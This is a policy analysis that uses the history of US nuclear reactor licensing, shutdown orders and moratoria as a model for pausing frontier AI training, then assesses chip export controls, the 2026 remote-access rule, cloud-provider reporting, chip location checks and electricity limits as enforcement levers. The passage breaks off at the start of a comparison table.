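After the Second World War, reactors and their fuel were a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors but banned anyone from doing so without a licence. As printed in the United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), the ban applies to "any person within the United States" and covers making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a reactor, with an exception for military work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued these licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

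The licensing requirement applied to public and private owners alike. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has to apply for licences just as a utility with shareholders does.

The owners of nearly all the US reactors now running first needed a construction permit, then an operating licence before they could load fuel. By then they might have spent billions of dollars. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a combined licence that covers both steps, which it describes in its timeline as a way to make the process more efficient and predictable. Even with a combined licence, the owner must show that it has built the plant as specified before it can load fuel.

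The Act also forbids anyone to possess enriched uranium or plutonium without authorisation, so a company that finished an unlicensed reactor would still have to find a fuel supplier willing to break the law.

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed full-time inspectors at the plants. On 27 November 1979 the resident inspector at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found the plant breaching its technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of a licence. The NRC responded with a notice of violation, proposed fines and an order modifying the licence.

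The government has several ways to deal with an owner that breaks the rules:

- *Immediately effective orders.* The NRC can make a plant shut down at once and hold any hearing afterwards.
- *Revocation.* It can take away a licence because of a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence's terms, or new facts that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place. It can then take back the fuel.
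- *Injunctions.* The attorney general can ask a federal court to forbid a violation, and anyone who disobeys the court risks punishment for contempt.
- *Civil penalties.* Congress authorised fines in 1969. In 1980 it raised the maximum to $100,000 per violation per day, which has since gone up with inflation.
- *Criminal penalties.* Wilfully running a reactor without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

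The NRC has rarely needed to turn an applicant down. When it denied a licence for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, Utility Dive called this the first denial of a commercial reactor licence that the commission had ever upheld. The French utility EDF wholly owned the company behind the project, and the Act bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. The moratoria on new reactors came about instead when the regulator left applications undecided.

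### Three pauses in licensing

The first of these pauses followed a lawsuit over the two original Calvert Cliffs reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of what they approve. The AEC had examined radiation closely but not other harms, such as the hot water that plants discharge into rivers and bays. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had to consider those harms too.

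The ruling affected 65 pending applications for 97 reactors, which would produce a total of 87,000 megawatts, according to Resources, a magazine published by the research institute Resources for the Future. About a third of the reactors were already under construction. The judges suggested that the AEC seriously consider a temporary halt to building, but the agency suspended work in only a few cases, and only partially. In November it let construction continue at Calvert Cliffs, reasoning that more building would do little environmental harm and that stopping would be very expensive.

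The AEC could be lenient about construction because it still controlled whether the plants could run. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that plants already under way "must still pass muster before going into full operation". Licensing slowed but did not stop. An NRC list of full-power licences includes two from 1971, four from 1972 and seven from 1973, and the true totals are higher because the list omits reactors that have since closed. The first Calvert Cliffs reactor got its licence in 1974, three years after the ruling.

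The pause after Three Mile Island was more complete. On 28 March 1979 one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors partly melted down, and the NRC stopped granting licences while it investigated. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC was directed, both internally and by Congress, to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. The NRC's list shows no full-power licences for 1979.

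Low-power testing resumed in February 1980, when the NRC licensed it at Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee. In August the NRC gave North Anna 2 in Virginia the first full-power licence since the Three Mile Island accident almost 17 months earlier. More than 40 other reactors got full-power licences over the following decade, so the pause delayed nearly finished plants but didn't stop them. Three Mile Island's other reactor was undamaged and had been down for refuelling at the time of the accident, but the NRC kept it shut until October 1985.

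The best-documented pause began in 2012 over nuclear waste. For years the NRC had relied on a general finding that used fuel could be stored safely after a reactor closed, and that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary". This meant it did not have to study the question again for each licence. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck the finding down. According to the NRC's *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs 3 Nuclear Project, LLC*, the judges objected that the agency had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and had not adequately examined leaks from the storage pools or the consequences of fires in them.

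Ten days later 24 campaign groups petitioned the NRC to suspend its final decisions. The commissioners agreed on 7 August, announcing that they would issue no licence that depended on the rejected finding (NRC, *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC*). Staff kept reviewing applications. The commission approved a replacement rule on 26 August 2014 and said final decisions could resume once it took effect (NRC, 2014).

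World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage* counts 24 licensing actions caught by the suspension:

| Type of decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Combined licences to build and run new reactors | 12 |
| Operating licence for a reactor under construction | 1 |
| Renewals of reactor operating licences | 8 |
| Renewals of licences to store used fuel | 2 |
| Early approval of a site | 1 |

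The pause was less disruptive than that suggests. By the end, only two of the 24 were otherwise ready for a final decision: the renewal for the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania and the one for the Calvert Cliffs fuel store. Even the campaigners said in their announcement, reprinted in Watershed Sentinel's *All Nuclear Reactor Construction &amp; Operating Licenses in US Frozen* (2012), that bad economics and cheaper fuels had already stymied most of the reactor projects. Reactors awaiting renewal also kept running, because an operator that applies in good time can continue past its licence's expiry until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2, north of New York City, did so from September 2013.

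A gap in the environmental analysis was enough to stop every licence that relied on it, and nobody had to show that any of these reactors was dangerous. The environmental law applies to the actions of federal agencies, so opponents could use it against a privately owned reactor only because the owner needed a federal licence.

### Shutting down running plants

Withholding licences does not affect reactors that already have them. To act on those, the NRC must issue orders, as it did two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident in a dispute about arithmetic.

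An earthquake shakes a pipe both sideways and up and down. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a computer program that worked out the two loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so that a load in one direction could cancel a load in the other. Suppose sideways shaking puts a load of +4 on a pipe support and vertical shaking a load of −3. The program would give a combined load of 1. The accepted method takes the square root of the sum of the squares:

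√(4² + 3²) = 5

The support might therefore have to carry five times the load its designers planned for. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, estimates that the loads calculated for the affected plants were a third to a sixth of what they should have been.

The mistake came to light by accident, after someone noticed that drawings for Beaver Valley gave the wrong weight for some valves and engineers who redid the calculations got higher stresses than before. The plant's owner reported this in October 1978. On 8 March 1979 NRC staff learned that the program was at fault, and over the next few days they reviewed the calculations at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston. On 13 March the agency ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours and stay shut: Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 (NRC, *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related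 Piping*, 1979).

The Surry orders, signed by Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, show that the law let the agency order reactors shut before anyone could object. The owner had 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing, but the reactors had to stay shut in the meantime. They could not restart until the owner had redone the calculations with a sound program and fixed any piping that fell short. Although no earthquake had happened and no pipe had failed, Denton could issue the orders once he concluded that a widespread weakness was possible.

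The orders stopped at most three of the five reactors, because Surry 2 was already down for repairs and Beaver Valley's owner had suspended operation on 9 March. Devanney's figure of 4.025 gigawatts taken offline counts all five. The NRC expected the work to be fairly quick, with Maine Yankee running again at the end of April and the last plants by early June, if everything went well and no pipes needed changing.

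In 1983, the NRC gave the owners of five reactors 30 days to shut them down and inspect for cracked pipes, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Experts had told the commissioners that at least 11 other reactors had potentially dangerous cracks.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. It confirmed that some had done so periodically for at least five months, mostly on night shifts, and that managers either knew or should have known. Seven days after receiving the report, it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refuelling, and neither unit could restart until the company running the plant had produced a detailed plan for following the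 rules.

The commissioners lifted the order two years later. By then the shutdown had cost the Philadelphia Electric Company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). The fine was a record, above the previous high of $900,000 (the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*), but the full amount was only about 0.5% of what the shutdown cost the company. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present and former operators, the first time it had penalised individual operators (the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*).

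The NRC does not always use this power. Security guards later slept on duty at the same plant, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the agency for neither shutting the reactors nor fining anyone. In February 2008 the agency gave the owner a "White" finding, a low-severity grade on its scale of safety violations. The two cases differ because operators run the reactor and guards don't, but they show how much enforcement depends on the regulator's judgement.

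### California's ban on new plants

States can also block reactors, but only for some reasons. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Existing plants could keep operating. Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued, arguing that nuclear regulation belonged to the federal government.

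The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It agreed that Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government, and said a state ban based on safety would be invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed more power stations, which kinds, and at what cost. California argued that without a way to dispose of waste, reactors might run out of storage space and have to close, leaving customers to pay for them. The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to investigate whether the state had another motive.

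The utilities also argued that the law defeated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. The Court answered that Congress had not wanted to promote it unconditionally, and had left states enough authority to slow or even stop its development for economic reasons, whether or not the NRC would license a reactor.

New York took a different approach to the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which it planned to buy and dismantle. In 1989, when the NRC was about to award the $5.5 billion plant a full-power licence, the utility that owned it was close to selling it to the state for $1. In return, the utility could raise its electricity rates by up to 5% a year for ten years. Customers would cover much of the loss, which presumably made it easier for the utility to give up a finished reactor.

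### Why reactors were easy to control

The physical nature of reactors made the law much easier to enforce. The 97 reactors affected by the Calvert Cliffs ruling were at a limited number of sites, and each was a large industrial building that needed cooling water and power lines. A company could not build one secretly or move it to another state when the rules changed.

Construction also took years. TVA began building Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee in 1973 and got a low-power licence in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Wins Low-Power License*. Work on Watts Bar 2 also began in 1973, stopped in 1985 when the reactor was about 80% complete, resumed in 2008 and finished in time for a licence in October 2015, as Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Watts Bar 2 Nuclear Power Plant Operating License* (2015) reported. These are extreme cases, but even a fast project gave the regulator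 several years' warning, whereas the illustrative AI training run worked out earlier would take 35 days.

The government could also control reactors through their fuel. Only a few plants in the world could enrich uranium for power reactors, and for the first decades the government's own plants enriched nearly all the uranium for American utilities. A reactor also has to be refuelled every year or two, whereas an AI chip keeps working for years after a company buys it.

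Utilities could tolerate a pause more easily than most companies. They could burn coal or gas, or buy electricity from neighbouring utilities. Most also had a local monopoly, so their customers couldn't leave for a rival whose reactor had started sooner.

### Limits and political pressure

Some American reactors have always operated outside NRC licensing. The Navy runs its own under the military exception, and the Department of Energy oversees many research and test reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a pilot programme for privately developed test reactors outside its national laboratories and aim to start at least three by 4 July 2026. The department authorises these reactors, though their developers would need an NRC licence to sell power commercially. The programme shows that a government can move some reactors away from a strict regulator without changing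 the licensing law.

The regulator has also been under pressure for as long as it has existed. The AEC had to both promote and police nuclear power, a conflict that led Congress to split the agency and create the NRC. Electricity shortages also put pressure on the AEC. In October 1971, three months after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the chairman of the Federal Power Commission warned the AEC that unfinished nuclear plants were due to supply 16% of the country's spare capacity for the following summer. After the 1979 shutdown orders, John Dingell, who chaired the House subcommittee on energy, wrote to the NRC about the decision and about testimony on Stone & Webster's behalf. The NRC's chairman replied that the agency had not been assured the five plants could shut down safely in an earthquake (NRC, 1979).

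Presidential pressure became much more direct in 2025. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May, Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of such caution. He ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing ones running within 12, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

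The pauses of 1979 and 2012 worked because the NRC could leave applications undecided for as long as it thought necessary. A firm 18-month limit would make that harder, though it wouldn't force the NRC to approve applications. A court could still block licences, as one did in 2012, because a presidential order cannot set aside an act of Congress.

### Whether licensing stifled the industry

Critics of the NRC argue that licensing made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities gave up on them, and that the country burned more coal and gas as a result. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* describes one way this could happen. A builder would settle on a design, the regulator would change the safety rules, and workers would have to alter what they had already built. The society says the Calvert Cliffs decision made this problem worse and Three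 Mile Island made it worse by an order of magnitude. The Energy Innovation Reform Project adds that the reforms that followed the accident frustrated licensees.

Watts Bar 1 was projected to cost $370 million when construction began and ended up costing $6.8 billion, about eighteen times as much. General inflation explains only part of the increase, since consumer prices more than tripled over the period.

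Licensing was only one of several causes of the delays and the halt in new reactor construction. TVA considered Watts Bar complete in 1985, then had to withdraw its license application because its own employees raised safety concerns. That is hard to blame on a slow regulator. The American Nuclear Society's list of causes includes inexperienced builders, whose errors meant equipment had to be removed and reinstalled, and the AEC's difficulty in reviewing a growing number of different designs. No company began building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, which the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes largely to cheaper gas generation and the construction delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

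The dates support this reply on the pauses themselves. New construction had dried up before Three Mile Island, and few projects were ready to proceed when the 2012 suspension ended. The wider charge is harder to dismiss because changing rules caused some of the delays that the World Nuclear Association mentions. Licensing probably did raise costs substantially, though it's hard to say how much of the industry's decline this explains. A similar power over another technology would likely bring some of the same delay and expense, since a regulator that can stop a project by waiting can also stop one by being slow or too cautious.

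### The six tests applied to reactor licences

*Reach* is very good within the United States. The ban covers any person, however rich, and the main exceptions are the military and the Department of Energy. It has no effect on reactors that other countries build for themselves.

A reactor is hard to hide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the agency can miss what people do inside it. Operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant slept on duty for at least five months before the NRC acted, and the agency learned of it from a tip.

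A new reactor stays off until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows it to start. Once licensed, a plant can run until the NRC orders it to stop, which is why the NRC's power to issue immediate orders matters so much.

The main penalty is the shutdown itself. A utility that ignored a shutdown order would also face an injunction, the loss of its licence and fuel, and possible prison sentences for its managers, so defiance would make little sense.

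Companies had few ways to run a commercial reactor without a licence. But they didn't need a reactor to sell electricity, since there were plenty of other ways to do it, and this probably made them less tempted to fight the licensing requirement.

The restrictions varied in *staying power*. The licence requirement has lasted since 1954, and only Congress can repeal it. The NRC ended its own pauses much sooner, the 1979 pause within about 17 months and the 2012 pause within just over two years. California's ban has lasted far longer than those pauses. The state legislature tied its end to a solution for nuclear waste, and the United States still has no permanent repository for used fuel from power reactors.

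## Control of chips and rented computing power

A utility needed government permission to hold reactor fuel as well as to run a reactor. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to that fuel. A large training run takes tens of thousands of them, few companies can make them, and the United States already decides which foreign buyers may have the best ones. But an American company can buy as many as it can afford and use them in the United States without government permission.

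### Chips as a kind of fuel

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of them, along with the leading chips of Nvidia's American competitors. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that could direct any one of these companies could slow the supply of chips to almost every developer outside China.

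A large training run is also hard to hide. The chips constantly exchange results, so a developer usually puts them in one building, or in a few buildings connected by very fast links. Together they use so much electricity that a local utility could not overlook it.

However, chips don't need replacing the way reactor fuel does. If Nvidia stopped selling them, every developer could go on training with the ones it had. Reactor fuel also has hardly any use outside a reactor, while the chips that train a model can also answer customers' questions, rank videos or simulate the weather, so a regulator can't tell from a purchase what the buyer intends to do.

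Unlike uranium, chips also get better every year or so. Developers are improving their training methods too, so they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A limit that looks strict today may therefore be loose in a few years.

A freeze on chip sales would therefore do little to stop the next training run. It would mostly limit the size of runs a year or two later, once developers had outgrown the machines they already owned.

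### How many chips a large run needs

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the size of the illustrative run worked out earlier. An H100, the Nvidia chip that developers bought in great numbers in 2023 and 2024, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that 40% of this is useful work. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

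10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the other equipment and cooling double that, the run needs about 45 megawatts, roughly what 37,000 American homes use. The rows below apply the same assumptions to other numbers of chips.

| H100s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Electricity | What the number corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 10½ years | 1 MW | The most an overseas data centre can offer Chinese companies without triggering a new US licensing rule |
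| 7,000 | 14 months | 10 MW | A data centre of the size that US officials told exporters in 2025 to look at closely |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 45 MW | The run worked out above |
| 220,000 | 13 days | 310 MW | About as many chips as Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents |

An inspector could find a 45-megawatt site through the electricity company, but a one-megawatt site would be much harder to tell apart from an ordinary business.

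Newer chips reduce the number needed. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Nvidia's later B200 has an estimated TPP of about 36,000 (National Law Review, 2026), so about 14,000 B200s could do the work of 32,000 H100s.

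### What the law requires now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. It normally presumes it will refuse a licence, but it considers applications to send certain less powerful chips to China case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It presumes it will approve licences for the United Arab Emirates and some other destinations.

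Since November 2026, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. A recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

The "less powerful" chips can still support a large training run. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers received. It also required an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it left the United States, and recipients to screen out unauthorised remote users.

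By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had approval for 150,000. If all of Tencent's chips were H200s, it could have trained four models at once, each using 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

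None of this applies to an American company that buys chips to use in the United States. The government has no established way to block the sale, apart from whatever the president could order under the Defense Production Act.

Existing policy may even make chips easier for such a company to get. The cap on sales to China reserves most of the supply for Americans, and in 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies first claim on AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got the measure out of that year's defence bill. The controls exist largely to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones, while a domestic moratorium would have to restrain the American developers.

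### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS issued a rule to close this gap, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because it is an interim final rule, companies must obey it while BIS collects comments.

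Suppose an American supplier wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan that will rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Any such shipment to five countries now needs a licence. Japan is not one of them, so whether this shipment needs a licence depends on the customer.

The subsidiary counts as Chinese because the rule is based on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule covers companies from Macau and from 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also applies when a customer uses an intermediary. If a Japanese company rented the chips and trained a model for a Chinese client, the supplier would have to count that, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

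The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million, so the shipment to Japan needs a licence. If the subsidiary rented only 700, the total would be 11.1 million and the supplier would not need one. BIS adds together data centres that share their workloads, even if they are linked only by software, so splitting a large cluster between two sites does not avoid the limit. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, and the supplier must report that use to BIS.

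Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is very likely, so the supplier must find out who the Japanese data centre's tenants are. It must obtain the data centre's screening records, including checks on whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those tenants. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

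The obligations continue after delivery. The supplier must warn the data centre that it will need permission to rent more than the threshold to a listed customer. According to a separate National Law Review (2026) summary, this applies to chips already installed abroad, whoever exported them. The rule has no exception for overseas data centres that American companies run.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule does not define "significant", though 12 million TPP is the obvious guess. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days is also unclear. A data centre that misses the deadline may face restrictions on future chip exports, which could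 hurt a business that needs to keep buying new hardware.

BIS set the threshold well below what a frontier developer uses. A customer with 757 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, 1/42 of the run worked out above. Faster chips would not raise that total much, because the limit is set in TPP rather than number of chips, so it allows 757 H100s but only 222 of Nvidia's B300s.

Better training methods would shrink the margin, however. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, then after about five and a half years a customer just under the limit could reach in 90 days the level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The true rate is uncertain, but the threshold would need regular revision.

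The rule also leaves some ways to rent more. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though using them together for a single run would probably make them "linked". It could also rent chips in American data centres. National Law Review points out that the rule does not apply to these chips because they have not left the country.

### Whether BIS had the power

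BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is about sending items abroad. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

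BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over this kind of access, but Congress has not passed it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, says this leaves it unclear whether BIS can lawfully impose every part of the rule. A challenger would certainly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

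BIS has a reasonable case for new shipments, because export rules have long restricted goods according to what the seller knows about their use, and the supplier in the example is still exporting chips. Its case is weaker for chips that reached an overseas data centre years ago, because it treats a change in who rents them as an in-country "transfer" even though their location and owner have not changed. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

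BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since October 2023. A rule from that month restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always applied when such a company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, and advises violators to report themselves. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion could fairly object that it had no warning.

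The rule's origins make its future harder to predict. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, although BIS administers export controls. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Even if courts uphold the whole rule, BIS could not use it to stop Anthropic from training a model in Memphis, because neither the chips nor the customer is foreign. But Congress could borrow some of the rule's methods in a law of its own. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that BIS now requires licences based on services that companies provide with the hardware. A domestic law that did the same could restrict developers that rent chips as well as those that own them.

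### Cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider is well placed to notice a large training run because it knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long. The 32,000-chip run would take about 69 million chip-hours, an order no provider could overlook. The provider can also calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the speed of the chips, without reading the customer's data.

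It is harder to tell what the customer is doing with the machines. Pretraining usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, while the load from people using a finished model rises and falls during the day. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for users, and a developer could try to disguise a training run by mixing the two kinds of work. A provider could avoid the problem by capping each customer's total compute, but this would also restrict the sale of existing models.

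If the law required it, the provider could report a suspicious run to the government and shut off the customer's access. It could do this in minutes, far faster than an agency could inspect a building. Without such a law, the provider would have to honor its contract. The 90-day notice period in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, for example, is long enough to finish the run calculated above.

The Commerce Department proposed part of such a system in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict or ban particular accounts. President Trump had ordered the identity checks at the end of his first term, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in 2023. The department did not finish the rule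 while Biden was in office, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal has apparently gone no further. It would not have helped much with a domestic moratorium, since it did not cover American customers.

Some of the largest developers have no outside cloud provider to report them. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, and Meta and SpaceXAI also run their own data centres. A rule for cloud providers would have to treat such a company as its own provider and rely on it to report itself.

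Developers that do rent computing power often have close financial ties to their providers. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. A provider that cut off a developer it had invested in would lose a major customer and reduce the value of its stake. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments also give its suppliers good reason to keep it running. Banks report their own customers for suspected money laundering despite a similar conflict of interest, because the law punishes them if they don't. Cloud providers would need to face a similar threat.

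### Smuggling and location checks

Chip controls also depend on the chips staying where the seller sent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as the rules on China tightened. Data centres there also rented chips to Chinese companies, apparently legally, so the imports alone do not prove smuggling.

More specific allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast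 Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The listing is an administrative decision, not a conviction, but it suggests that officials took the concerns seriously. It came about a year after the case went to the Justice Department, which was long enough for several training runs.

A chip that can report its location would make smuggling easier to detect. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip should be within about 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, since the network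 may just be busy.

Chipmakers resisted compulsory checks. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although nobody has yet shown how well tracking works against a determined smuggler.

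Location checks would be most useful to a moratorium alongside a limit on who may have chips. By themselves, they would show that 32,000 chips were in Texas but not whether anyone was using them to train a model.

### The bills in the defence act

Congress may soon put some of these controls into law. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the act then, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

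- *AI Overwatch Act*: this would stop Nvidia and others from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft with a permanent one. It also has provisions against remote access, which could put part of the November rule on firmer legal ground.
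- *Chip Security Act*: the Commerce Department would have to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- *Match Act*: this is meant to bring allies' limits on selling chipmaking machines to China into line with American ones. The government would negotiate first and then apply its own controls to foreign companies.

The Chip Security Act leaves the department a lot of choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Occasional inspections could satisfy that version, and Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the text she quotes supports both points. The bill covers only chips sent to or within a foreign country, so chips in American data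 centres would need no tracking.

The Match Act comes closest to controlling something like fuel, because chipmaking machines, unlike chips, need regular servicing. An early version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China. The current version lets them do so with American permission. A factory that lost this service might gradually produce fewer chips, though its existing chips would keep working.

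The bills have support from both parties. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to work to keep them in the defense bill, and the White House contributed provisions on overseas data centres without endorsing the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). However, none of the three bills would keep chips from American companies, and support for keeping chips from China does not imply support for doing so.

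Opponents argue that controls help foreign competitors. A former congressman, writing for Townhall, recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts so they could sell them free of American rules. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, and cites Huawei's shipments in China, which rose to 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

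The Chinese government wants domestic suppliers, so Huawei would have had reason to expand even without the controls, and it's unclear how much they contributed to its growth. Still, the more chips China can make, the less an American limit on chips can help enforce a worldwide moratorium.

### Limits on electricity

Electricity is the one input that a data centre uses up, and the centre stops working almost immediately without it. Physically, electricity therefore resembles reactor fuel more closely than chips do. But officials decide on new grid connections based on cost and reliability, and they have no established authority to disconnect a paying customer because of the model it is training.

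Responsibility is also divided. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, regional organisations run much of the grid, and states regulate local utilities. In June 2026 FERC commissioner David LaCerte said that the commission would dictate solutions if the regional organisations failed to deal with its concerns about very large users of electricity (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). By the end of November developers still did not have the quick federal route they wanted. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, described the system as more fractured than ever.

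A pause on new power connections, such as Texas's in August 2026, can delay new data centres. It does not affect those that already have power, and a company that does not want to wait can generate its own, as xAI did in Memphis. States might still use such pauses to slow growth. They could justify them on economic grounds, as California did with its restrictions on reactors, and cite the effect of data centres on household electricity bills.

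### The six tests applied to chips and cloud computing

| Test | Chip export controls | Cloud providers |
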